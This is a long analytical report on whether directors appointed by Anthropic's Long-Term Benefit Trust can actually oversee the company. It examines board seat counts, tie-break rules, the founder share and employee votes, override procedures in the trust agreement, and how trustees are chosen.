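# Do directors appointed by safety-focused trustees provide real oversight of AI companies?

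## What trustee-appointed directors are for, and what real oversight requires

A trustee-appointed director is a board member whom trustees, rather than investors or founders, elect and can remove. Anthropic has adopted this arrangement, and OpenAI has adopted a similar one. The founders of both companies believed that advanced artificial intelligence could do very great harm, and they wanted people with no financial stake to be able to stop a dangerous decision. Whether these people could stop one depends on company law, who they are, and what they learn in time to act, and outsiders can see only part of this.

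Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company develops the Claude models and has traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

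OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, may go public as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Its nonprofit board, whose members had no duty to shareholders to raise profits, fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned five days later, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

### Boards, duties and shares

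A board of directors is a small group that oversees a company but does not run it from day to day. The directors choose, supervise and can dismiss the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. In an ordinary company, the stockholders elect the directors, and only the stockholders can remove or sue them. In the essay that set out the Trust's design, Anthropic added that companies often pay directors in shares, which ties the directors' wealth to the share price.

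Directors also owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty for the company and its stockholders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's offer for Twitter in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. The offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that, according to Gadinis, refusing it would have breached their duty, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum.

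Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company's conduct affects and the public purpose stated in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, its directors might have had to consider more than the price.

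The form does little, though, to help the public hold directors to the balance. Members of the public cannot elect, remove or sue a director, however much a decision affects them. Anthropic conceded in its essay that although the law permits the board to put public interests ahead of profit in a given case, it makes directors answerable only to stockholders. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) pointed out that the company also told investors it could not assure them it would achieve its purpose. It said so in its prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public.

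Anthropic made the trustees a special kind of stockholder through a share class. Shares in the same class carry the same rights, and a company can issue one class with votes but no claim on profits and another with the reverse. Anthropic has five classes, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which draws on the prospectus. Public investors buy Class A shares, with one vote each. Employees other than the founders hold Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters, and strategic business partners hold Class N shares, which generally carry none. A company of the seven co-founders holds the single Class F share (the founder share), with 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters. The Trust holds the Class T share, which elects most of the directors and carries no economic rights. Company law reserves the election and removal of directors for stockholders, and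 the Class T share gives these powers to people who gain nothing when the stock rises.

Being appointed by the Trust does not make someone an "independent director". An independent director has no job at the company and no material tie to it under the relevant legal or stock-exchange test, regardless of who elected them. Companies on Nasdaq typically need an independent committee to nominate board members, but the exchange exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder has power over the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust. It has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on the nominating committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

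### From the trustees to the release of a model

Trustees choose directors but do not sit on the board. After engineers build and test a new model, the chief executive either decides to release it or takes the question to the board. The directors can approve, delay or forbid the release. The trustees have no such powers, but they can elect and remove the Trust-appointed directors. NDTV Profit also found nothing in the prospectus that lets the Trust dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

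To stop a release that their own appointees supported, the trustees would have to learn of the plan, agree among themselves, remove some of those directors and find replacements. The new directors would then have to meet and outvote the rest, and the chief executive would have to obey them or be fired. This could take weeks, but a company that has finished testing a model can release it in a day.

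The arrangement therefore has to work mainly by giving directors a reason to take safety seriously before anyone asks, because they know the trustees can end their terms. This was Anthropic's own theory. The board would still make the important decisions, but a majority of its members would answer to the Trust as well as to stockholders. The company had extreme events in mind and did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy. Its example was making sure that its leaders evaluate future models for catastrophic risks rather than put being first in the market above everything else.

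The trustees also have a right to advance notice of certain key board actions and a right to request information from the company, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023). The three lawyers helped design the Trust as Anthropic's outside counsel, so they know the documents well but are hardly neutral about them. Notice and information let a trustee warn or persuade a director, but give the trustee no power to decide.

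### The argument for such appointments

The case for trustee-appointed directors rests on four premises:

1. Commercial pressure distorts decisions about safety.
2. People who hold no equity in the company do not share that pressure.
3. People who care about safety will recognise a dangerous decision.
4. Power over the board lets them act on what they recognise.

The claim about commercial pressure has the best support. Anthropic described it in terms of externalities, the effects of a transaction on people who never agreed to it. A customer who dislikes a product can demand a lower price, but someone on the other side of the world who bears a small added risk of catastrophe cannot demand compensation. Jan Leike, who helped lead safety work at OpenAI, complained when he left in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and TIME reports that Altman acknowledged the criticism.

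Anthropic also faces financial pressure. The Tech Portal puts its purchase and lease commitments, nearly all of them for computing power and infrastructure, at about $895 billion, with almost $70 billion due within twelve months. The company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, so it is in no immediate danger. But it needs to grow fast to meet commitments on that scale, and a long delay to a major model would slow that growth. Anthropic maintains that safety and revenue support each other on most days. That may well be true, but the argument for oversight depends only on the rare days when they don't.

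It is less clear how far a lack of equity protects anyone. Anthropic states that the trustees hold no shares and take no part in its profits. But the directors vote on a release, and a rule about trustees' holdings doesn't determine what directors own. Having no equity also removes only a personal motive for giving way, and people with money at stake can still apply pressure. In 2023 OpenAI's directors had no duty to raise profits, yet they faced a campaign from Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees whose equity was at risk.

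The premise about recognising danger looks the weakest of the four, because caring about safety is different from knowing how to read a test result. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading of the prospectus that the Trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This is one reader's impression, but the distinction matters. A trustee or director with a background in law or public health might well notice that a company had skipped a test, or had changed the pass mark the week before, but might have no idea whether the test was any good. The premise is easier to believe if it claims only that trustees and directors can recognise bad procedure.

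Critics say the appointees come from the company's own social and professional networks and so will hesitate to confront people they know. They also say the appointees mostly endorse the company's framework for building dangerous technology safely, and so will rarely want to stop something the framework allows.

The Trust has power over the board on paper, with a majority of the seats, but it is unclear whether that power would survive a dispute. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the AI Lab Watch project, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust, on terms the company had not published.

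The Harvard scholars Fried and Reiter have the opposite worry. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026), they argue that both AI companies take billions from investors who want profits and then let self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to give up. They cite the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's as a warning, because they think its guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. On this view, an investors' override is a sensible precaution. If nobody could cancel the Trust's power, trustees would keep it whether their judgement was good or bad.

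### Four conditions, and one release

In this report, real oversight means that overseers can learn of a dangerous decision in time, are able and willing to change it, and can keep their positions and powers afterward. This requires four things. Overseers need power, meaning enough votes or authority to change the decision. They need information, meaning the relevant facts while there is still time to use them. They need the willingness to rule against the company's leaders when the facts call for it, even if the consequences are severe. And they need security from removal, so that people who lose by a decision cannot respond by removing the overseers or cancelling their powers.

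Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, call for independent overseers who can bind the company and whose funding it cannot take back, standards that the company cannot change at its convenience, and published decisions. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about what users may post, so they are recommending something like their own institution. Binding decisions correspond to power, and protected funding to security. Fixed standards and published decisions mainly help outsiders check whether the overseers are willing to act. Yoshino and Lemos say less about what overseers learn before they decide, perhaps because the Oversight Board can read a disputed post for itself. A board ruling on an unreleased model depends on the company for nearly everything it knows.

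Oversight requires all four conditions, so strength in one does not make up for the absence of another. As an invented example, if each condition independently had an 80% chance of holding, all four would hold about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). In practice, the conditions are not independent. Directors who expect to lose their seats become less willing to object, and executives may tell less to directors who object often.

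An invented case shows how each can fail. A company plans to release a model on a Monday. In the last round of tests, the model sometimes gave usable help to a tester posing as someone making a biological weapon. The safety team asks the directors for an eight-week delay to fix the problem. A rival will probably release a comparable model in three weeks, and a large contract depends on the Monday release.

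Suppose first that the trustee-appointed directors lack power. The trustees have elected only three of the seven directors. All three have read the results and vote for the delay, but they lose four to three. A fourth seat would not help if the board had left release decisions to the chief executive. The directors could then urge him to wait, vote to take back the decision, or dismiss him, which is a drastic step over an eight-week delay.

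The trustees' appointees could hold four seats and have full authority over releases, but still lack the information they need to use that authority well. In the briefing for a board meeting, they might read that the model passed its tests, while nobody sends them the appendix containing the failed runs. They would then approve the release unanimously and learn about the failures a month later, after the model had already been available to anyone who wanted its help.

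Now suppose the directors have the appendix but lack the willingness to block a release. The chief executive argues that the rival's safeguards are worse, and that a delay would hand the market to a more dangerous product. Two of the four Trust-appointed directors agree with him, and the release goes ahead by five votes to two. This failure is the hardest to identify, because the chief executive could be right. A director who weighs his argument against the test results and then votes for release has done the job. A director lacks willingness only if no result, however bad, would have changed their vote. Outsiders cannot tell the two kinds of director apart from a single vote, but they might be able to from a series of decisions or from published reasons.

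Finally, suppose that all four directors vote for the delay but are not protected from removal. The share price falls. Stockholders with enough votes to override the trustees remove the directors, and in the third week their replacements release the model with the fault still in it. The first three conditions were met, but the release was held back for less than half of the intended delay. The next directors will remember what happened to their predecessors, which will weaken their oversight even when nobody overrides them. Something similar happened at OpenAI, where two of the directors who had dismissed Altman resigned after his return.

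Security for overseers requires only that people who lose money from a delay should not be able to end it early by removing those who ordered it. Removal must still be possible in some cases. Directors answer to the trustees because the trustees can remove them, and Fried and Reiter have a point about guardians who go wrong. Yoshino and Lemos propose fixed, staggered terms with removal only for cause, whereas Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms.

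## Count the board seats the trustees control

A board decides most things by majority vote, so the Trust's power over a decision depends on how many directors it may elect and how many of those seats are filled. In April 2026 the Trust could elect four directors, and all four seats were filled. By the end of May only three were, and on an even-numbered board one missing director can change the outcome of a vote.

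### The Class T share

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed on 26 October 2026, the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors", who make up a majority of the authorised seats. The Class T share has no vote on the other three directors or on other matters that go to stockholders generally, such as a shareholder proposal. General stockholders elect those three directors, and the founder share dominates that vote.

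One share is enough because nobody else holds Class T shares. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the Trust had 1,000 of them until September 2026, when Anthropic combined them into one. The change did not affect the Trust's votes.

The trustees can probably remove a Class T director for any reason, including how the director voted. The registration statement's cover pages don't make misconduct a condition of removal. Delaware's corporation statute lets stockholders remove directors without cause, and where one class of stock elects a director, only that class votes on such a removal. The word "generally" allows for exceptions, though, and one may arise later. Once most of the co-founders have left, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Under Delaware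 law, stockholders need cause to remove a director from a board divided this way, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. The trustees could therefore have less control over their appointees just as the founders' influence ends.

The trustees also may not be able to choose freely for all four seats. The charter refers to a "Voting Agreement" to which the Trust seems to be a party. The agreement was not public in early October, and loops suggested it might bind the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. thezvi, reading the prospectus, called one of the four Class T seats "trickier" than the others.

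### Advance notice

The Class T share also entitles the Trust to advance notice of some corporate actions. In 2023 Anthropic described these only as actions that could significantly alter the corporation or its business. AI Lab Watch later obtained the charter from the State of Delaware, and its post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports a more specific rule. From July 2024, Anthropic had to give the Trust five calendar days to intervene before selling or transferring stock with half or more of the total voting power. The post favors a 2% threshold but acknowledges uncertainty about how much that would burden the company.

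In the charter as of 7 October 2026, loops found requirements to give notice when a majority of the shares or a sufficiently capable model is transferred. The second requirement presumably concerns handing a model to another organisation, rather than offering it to customers.

With five days' notice, the trustees could call every director and replace some of them if they already had candidates in mind, but they would hardly have time to search for candidates. Neither AI Lab Watch nor loops lists ordinary model releases among the actions that require notice. In the hypothetical Monday release, the trustees would probably have to learn about the failed tests from a director or by asking the company.

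### The schedule and the delays

Anthropic did not give the Trust a board majority at once. Its 2021 investment documents provided for a Long-Term Benefit Committee, which was not due to elect a director until 2023. The company replaced the committee with the Trust, which would elect directors on a gradual schedule. Anthropic argued that a young company often works best with few people to consult, and that checks become more important as its effects on society grow. A slow start would also let it correct the Trust's design, which it called an experiment.

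The schedule gave the Trust one director out of five, then two, and finally three, as time passed or the company raised enough money. According to the charter, as quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the Trust would gain its third seat on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The fundraising condition was met first. AI Lab Watch put the date for the third seat in November 2024, so the board must have made its determination around March of that year.

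The Trust filled its seats much later than it could have. It was due to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic didn't announce the appointment of Jay Kreps until May 2024. The Trust appointed Reed Hastings in May 2025, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Chris Liddell joined on 13 February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026), and Vas Narasimhan followed on 14 April. The table pairs seats with directors in order of appointment.

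| Seat | When the Trust could fill it | Director | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | September 2023 (planned) | Kreps, May 2024 | 8 months |
| Second | July 2024 | Hastings, May 2025 | 10 months |
| Third | November 2024 | Liddell, February 2026 (probably a Trust appointee) | 15 months |
| Fourth, after the board grew to seven | Date unclear | Narasimhan, April 2026 | Unclear |

Critics noticed the first delay at the time. One commenter under *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* suspected that Anthropic had timed the announcement of Kreps to pre-empt bad publicity from that post, though the commenter thought the appointment had been planned for a while. Another thought the timing was probably a coincidence. The critics also pointed out that the Trust was supposed to add a fifth director. The board stayed at four because another director left as Kreps arrived.

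Anthropic kept its public promise of 2023 that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The company announced that majority in April 2026, about thirteen months before the last date the charter allowed. But the trustees had been entitled to it since November 2024, seventeen months earlier. They may have been careful, since good directors are hard to find and a bad one is embarrassing to remove. Even so, trustees who need most of a year to fill a seat when nothing is wrong would struggle to replace two directors in the week before a release.

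### Who held the fourth seat

When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic stated that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board. It listed seven directors: Narasimhan, Kreps, Hastings, Liddell, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi. A majority would require four Trust appointees, but R&D World's *Anthropic's oversight trust just hit majority control* (2026) notes that the company had publicly credited the Trust with appointing only three of them. Those three were Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan.

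The fourth was probably Liddell, whom loops identified by elimination after assigning the Amodeis to the two seats that common stockholders elect and Razavi to the one that investors with preferred shares elect. A commenter under *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* believed instead that Daniela Amodei's seat passed to the Trust in November 2024 and that the trustees never replaced her, but could not recall a clean source for this. The reading by loops deserves more weight because it is more recent and starts from the charter as amended in September 2026, but it is also an inference.

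If the other theory were right, the majority that Anthropic announced in April would have included the chief executive's sister, and four votes against him would have been much harder to assemble than the count implied. The calculations below assume that the fourth director was Liddell.

### Four of seven, then three of six

Kreps stepped down on 22 May 2026. That left six directors, three chosen by the Trust and three by stockholders. The seat was still empty on 7 October, when loops said the Trust "should really get on filling that vacant seat". According to loops, the charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie.

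Suppose the three directors from outside the Trust vote together, and the Trust-appointed directors want to pass a motion they oppose.

| State of the board | All Trust-appointed directors agree | One of them sides with the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four of seven | Motion passes, 4–3 | Motion fails, 3–4 |
| Three of six, no tie-break | Motion fails, 3–3 | Motion fails, 2–4 |
| Three of six, chief executive breaks ties | He decides, 3–3 | Motion fails, 2–4 |

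When the board is full, the Trust-appointed directors can win a vote on their own, but only if they all vote together. With the vacancy, they also need a vote from one of the Amodeis or Razavi.

If no one can break a tie, the effect of a 3–3 vote depends on the motion before the board. In the example of the eight-week delay, a tie keeps the model in the laboratory if the company needs the board's approval to release it. If the chief executive may release the model unless the board forbids it, a tie lets him go ahead. A chief executive who can break ties gets his way in both cases. The tie-break therefore matters most where a release needs approval, because three united directors could otherwise block it.

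According to loops, it works only while the chief executive is also a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote. He would presumably have one if the board voted on whether to dismiss him. Delaware's default rule requires a majority of the directors present, so three votes out of six would not be enough to pass the motion if he stayed and abstained, but three out of five could pass it if he left.

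Delaware also requires a quorum, by default a majority of the whole board, before directors can act at a meeting. Under that default, four Trust-appointed directors could meet by themselves, but three could not, so the other three could block a vote on dismissing the chief executive by staying away. Anthropic's own rules may set a larger or smaller quorum. Unless the charter forbids it, Delaware lets a company's bylaws lower the quorum to as little as a third of the board, in which case three directors out of seven would be enough.

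The trustees can end this weakness themselves by electing a fourth director, which would turn a 3–3 board into a 4–3 board without removing anyone. An empty seat could be useful in a crisis if the trustees had a candidate ready, because filling it would be quicker than replacing a sitting director. But there is no sign that they left it open for that reason.

It is not clear whether the trustees have filled the fourth seat since October. The Tech Portal reported on the day of the listing that the Class T share elects four of the seven directors, but this describes the Trust's right to elect them, not how many are serving. The registration statement's phrase "authorized members" also counts seats, whether or not they are filled. The Reuters report on the filing, carried by KSL, mentions Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan in board roles and no fourth Trust appointee, which is consistent with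 a vacancy but does not prove one.

Whether the tie-break still exists is just as uncertain. loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again immediately before the listing, when the company planned to issue the new founder share. That amendment may have removed the tie-break or left it unchanged. Anyone judging the arrangement should check for it in the charter now in force, even if the seat is filled, because a single absence among the four, through illness or a conflict of interest, would produce another 3–3 vote.

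### What a majority cannot do

Four directors who agree can delay a model or dismiss the chief executive if the decision needs only a simple majority. According to loops, earlier versions of the charter required some matters to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the director whom preferred stockholders elected, and an unpublished agreement listed those matters. A bare majority from the Trust would have fallen short on them without the investors' director, because three of five directors is 60% and four of seven is 57%. The charter that loops read in October 2026 no longer contained the rule, though loops thought a separate private agreement with investors probably still gave that director some powers.

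The trustees have no vote on the board, and they cannot tell a director how to vote. A director who followed the trustees' instructions without weighing the merits would risk breaching their duty of care to the company.

Suppose the trustees conclude that the chief executive must be dismissed, but two of their four appointees support him. On a full board, the motion would fail by two votes to five. The trustees could replace those two directors, which might change the result to 4–3 in favour of dismissal. But the new directors would have a duty to the company to use their own judgement, and after a week of briefings from its executives, they might decide that he should stay. The trustees could then replace them too, but they would appear to be changing directors until they got the vote they wanted.

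### Controlled-company status

Nasdaq treats a company as controlled when one person, group or company holds more than half the voting power in director elections. Typically, the controlling owner is a family or a parent company, which has plenty of money at stake and little need for the exchange's help in supervising managers. Anthropic's controlling holder is the Trust, which has no money at stake.

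The status exempts a company from having a majority of independent directors and from leaving executive pay and director nominations to independent directors. The company must still have an independent audit committee. The Trust's power is supposed to put outsiders in charge of the board, but it has also exempted the company from the rule that would have kept Daniela Amodei off its nominating committee.

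The practical harm may be small. The Trust elects the Class T directors with its own share, so the committee's nominations should matter mainly for the other three seats, where the founders already have the decisive vote. The harm would be more serious if the trustees relied on the committee to suggest candidates for the Class T seats, because Daniela Amodei would then help find the directors who are supposed to oversee her and her brother.

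## Find out who can overrule or dissolve the trust

A majority of board seats gives the Trust little control if the people it obstructs can cancel its powers. Under the design announced in 2023, a large enough majority of stockholders could cancel them without the trustees' consent. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders have been able to do so since the listing, with the employees' support.

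### The failsafe of 2023

Anthropic announced in 2023 that "sufficiently large supermajorities" of its stockholders could change the Trust and its powers. A supermajority is a voting threshold well above half, such as two-thirds or 85%, but Anthropic gave no percentages. Morley and colleagues called this stockholder power a failsafe against the trustees' actions and a safeguard for stockholders.

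Anthropic justified the stockholders' power to overrule the trustees in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* by saying that the Trust was an experiment and might need correcting. The required supermajorities would rise as the Trust gained power, because the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher. This is a good argument for having some way to overrule the trustees. They elect their own successors, so without one, nobody could correct a group that had become careless. But it doesn't explain why stockholders should hold that power, when the Trust was meant to resist pressure from them.

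Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the AI Lab Watch posts, objected that nobody could assess the failsafe without knowing the thresholds. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, he pointed out that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold a large fraction of the shares. If so, a few phone calls might be enough to reach a 60% threshold, but a 95% threshold might be out of reach. He added that stockholders might never need to vote, because trustees might avoid provoking them for fear of losing their powers.

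Stein-Perlman also took the secrecy as a sign that the terms were weak, because he could hardly imagine another reason for it. That inference goes a little far, since companies keep most agreements with investors private by default. He accepted that other groups might reasonably have some power over the Trust.

He obtained the charter a month later and found part of the answer in it. AI Lab Watch reported that changing the charter's provisions on the Trust required both a special stockholder vote and the approval of at least 75% of the directors. If that rule still applies to the seven-seat board, six directors would have to agree, so any two Trust-appointed directors could block a change.

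This protected the Trust only against changes to the charter. A separate contract, the trust agreement, also governs the Trust, and Stein-Perlman expected stockholders to get most of their power over the Trust from that agreement. loops came to a similar view in October 2026. The charter then in force gave other stockholders no way to override the Trust, and the Trust's Class T stock could be converted into ordinary stock only with the Trust's consent. Any procedure for dissolving the Trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

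### How the founders vote their share

Anthropic announced its first confidential draft prospectus on 1 June 2026. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared the seven drafts that the company later made public and found that the first had no founder share. Control lay with the Trust in that draft, and a later amendment added the founder share.

The plan became public on 18 August, when *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported that it was meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure. Reuters had seen a draft containing the plan by 28 September, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* in The Straits Times.

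The seven co-founders hold the share through a company called Founder LLC, in which each has one vote, however much Anthropic stock they own. The founders decide by majority how to cast the share's 50.1% of the vote, so any four of them can control that vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Issuing more stock does not dilute the share. A founder could give away 98% of their own stock and still have a say in the controlling vote, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

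Each founder also owns Class A shares with 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together, the seven therefore have about 61% of the vote (50.1 + 7 × 1.6 = 61.3). Without the founder share, they would have about 22%.

If no majority of the founders agrees, the founder share's votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a stockholder proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. If 80% of the Class A votes are in favour, 80% of the founder share's votes also count in favour, and the proposal passes with 80% of the total. Public investors therefore decide the outcome when the founders are divided, which limits how much the share can protect the company from its investors but prevents a deadlock.

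### What the employees add

The founder share dominates ordinary stockholder votes, but the founders need employees to overrule the Trust. Employees vote through their Class E shares, which carry no economic rights. According to thezvi, how many of these shares an employee receives depends almost entirely on how much Anthropic stock they have pledged to charity.

This rule probably favours long-serving employees, who tend to have more stock to pledge. It may also favour people who care about more than their own wealth, since the pledged stock will not make them richer. But the charity receiving the stock gains when the price rises, so an employee who has pledged to it may not want a long delay to a model. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that an employee who joins a rival loses the Class E shares. A safety researcher who left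 for a competitor in protest would therefore lose any vote on the Trust's future.

Anthropic published the trust agreement on 26 October, along with the registration statement. Rijo lists the trust and founder agreements as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. This removes the main obstacle Stein-Perlman and loops had complained about, because outsiders no longer have to rely on the company's summary. Rijo's list has no voting agreement by that name, but it does include a stockholders' agreement. Private companies' voting agreements usually end when the company goes public, so the old one may have lapsed. Readers can check the stockholders' agreement to see whether the Trust is still bound in its choice of directors.

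The trust agreement should settle how hard the Trust is to overrule. That depends on the percentage of votes required, whose votes count, how quickly they can be collected, and whether the voters can dissolve the Trust or only narrow its powers.

An example shows why the distribution of votes matters. Its thresholds and holdings are invented, so an assessment of the real arrangement should use the terms in Exhibit 99.1 instead. Suppose an override needs the founder share and 75% of the Class E votes, and employees hold 100 million of those votes. The four Trust-appointed directors have ordered the eight-week delay from the earlier example, and the chief executive wants to cancel the Trust's power to elect them.

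He first needs three other founders to join him, which gives him the founder share. He then needs 75 million Class E votes. If 40 early employees hold 2 million votes each, any 38 of them can supply 76 million. Four founders and 38 employees could then overrule the Trust, even if the rest of the company's roughly 5,300 staff voted against them. If the votes were spread evenly across the staff, he would need almost 4,000 employees to reach the same 75% threshold.

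If the trust agreement still lets a supermajority of all stockholders override the trust, the founders' shares would also count toward that supermajority. The next table shows what fraction of the other stockholders' votes the founders would need at several possible thresholds, assuming the founders all agree and every share votes.

| Threshold | Needed from others if the founder share counts | Needed from others if only Class A shares count |
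| --- | --- | --- |
| More than half | None | 36% |
| Two-thirds | 14% | 57% |
| 75% | 35% | 68% |
| 85% | 61% | 81% |

If the founder share counts, the founders would need only about one in seven of the remaining votes to meet a two-thirds requirement. In that case, the other stockholders would have less than 39% of the total vote and could not reach any of these thresholds without the founders.

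### What happens when the founders leave

The founder share has no fixed end date. If Founder LLC has fewer than three founders for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins. When it ends, Anthropic redeems the founder share and the Class E shares for nothing, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

The share remains in effect with as few as three founders. If a simple majority still decides at that point, two people could direct 50.1% of the vote.

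The Trust should become much stronger once the share is gone, and thezvi expects it to run Anthropic from then on. But he expects the share to last well past the date by which Anthropic anticipates the singularity, the point at which AI development outruns human control or understanding. The Trust exists mainly for extreme events, and if Anthropic is right about when these could happen, the founders will still be able to overrule it, with the employees' help, in the years when it is needed most.

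It is less clear who could override the Trust afterwards. If the procedure depends on founders and employees voting through these two classes, it will have no voters left, and the trust agreement would need to name a successor or let the power lapse. Lichtenberg says the Class T share has no expiry date, but Anthropic has provided for that share to disappear too, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. If someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, but the new owner could remove them.

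### Whether the trustees agreed

It is unclear whether anyone asked the trustees about the founder share, or whether they agreed to it. Legal 500's account of the drafts treats the change as a matter of founder control and does not mention the trustees' consent.

At least one Trust-appointed director probably voted for the new class of common stock. Under Delaware law, creating one normally requires a charter amendment, which both the board and the stockholders must approve. On a board with three Trust-appointed directors and three others, the others could not have formed a majority by themselves if everyone attended. The chief executive is unlikely to have used his tie-breaking vote, because he was about to receive a seventh of the say over a controlling share and so probably had a conflict of interest.

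The trustees are a separate group and may have viewed the founder share differently. They could have welcomed it as protection against hostile investors, or disliked it but decided that a fight just before the listing would do more harm. If Anthropic rewrote the override itself in 2026, the 2023 terms suggest that either the trustees consented or a stockholder supermajority acted without them. In the second case, stockholders would already have used the failsafe to change the Trust's position. A public statement from the trustees could settle this.

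### Protection from investors, or from the Trust

Anthropic presents the founder share as protection for its mission. Its prospectus describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reported that the prospectus also warns the structure could make it harder to carry out an unwanted merger or remove directors.

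The Trust has real protection against investors. In 2024 Stein-Perlman worried that Amazon and Google might gather enough votes to overrule it. Both now hold Class N shares, which generally carry no votes, and all the Class A shares together can never have more than 49.9% of the vote. An investor who bought every share on the market would still lose an ordinary stockholder vote if the founders voted together against it. An investor who wanted to weaken the Trust would therefore have to persuade the founders first.

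The founders' financial interests are a weaker safeguard. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, according to Lichtenberg. At the opening price of $111.50, the roughly 237 million shares that Dario Amodei kept were worth about $26 billion, so even a fifth of them would be worth about $5 billion. He may well ignore that sum when deciding whether to release a model, but unlike the trustees, he has a large financial stake.

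The seven founders include Anthropic's chief executive, president and chief science officer, and the other four also hold senior jobs there. The Trust-appointed directors are supposed to check these leaders' decisions. In a dispute with the Trust, the founders would need votes for an override from employees who work for them.

The need for employees' votes is still a check. Many people at Anthropic joined because they worry about dangerous AI, and they might refuse to help a chief executive override the Trust after ignoring a frightening test result. They may also understand the result better than the trustees do. If so, the override might succeed only when the Trust had made a mistake.

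But the employees would be voting during a crisis, with the share price falling and their managers taking a side. Much would depend on whether they could see the test results and vote in secret. Anyone who had heard only the chief executive's account might sincerely believe the trustees were wrecking the company.

In 2024, a commenter on Stein-Perlman's post thought that Anthropic's leaders and employees already had far more practical power than its board. If most of the staff threatened to leave, the directors might have to give way whatever the documents allowed. On this view, the override only makes an existing power official. But a threat of mass resignation is public and risky for those who make it, while a vote under the trust agreement could be quicker and carry no such risk. The directors would also know that the founders had this option, which could make them less willing to order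 a delay.

Anthropic could have protected the mission from investors without giving the founders a way to overrule the Trust. It could have let the founders veto any change to the Trust that investors proposed, and required the trustees' consent to any change that the founders and employees proposed. Investors would have been just as unable to dismantle the Trust, but the founders would have had to persuade the trustees or wait for the eight weeks to pass.

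## Examine who chooses the trustees and whom they know

The founders would have less need to overrule the trustees if the trustees already shared their views. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, and all five had ties to people or funders close to the founders. The trustees have elected every new trustee since. These later trustees have fewer such ties, but none has made a career in AI safety.

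### How someone becomes a trustee

Anthropic said it searched for a year for the first trustees, interviewing candidates to find people of strong character who understood AI's risks and benefits. The board that chose them included Dario and Daniela Amodei, so two of the people the Trust was meant to check helped pick its members. Someone had to choose the first trustees, and investors would hardly have been better suited to it. The founders' influence should also fade as the original trustees leave.

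Sitting trustees elect new ones, much as the directors of a nonprofit hospital choose their successors. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. This is weaker than a veto, but trustees who have to work with the company would probably hesitate to appoint someone its chief executive strongly opposed. Outsiders would never hear about a candidate who dropped out at this stage.

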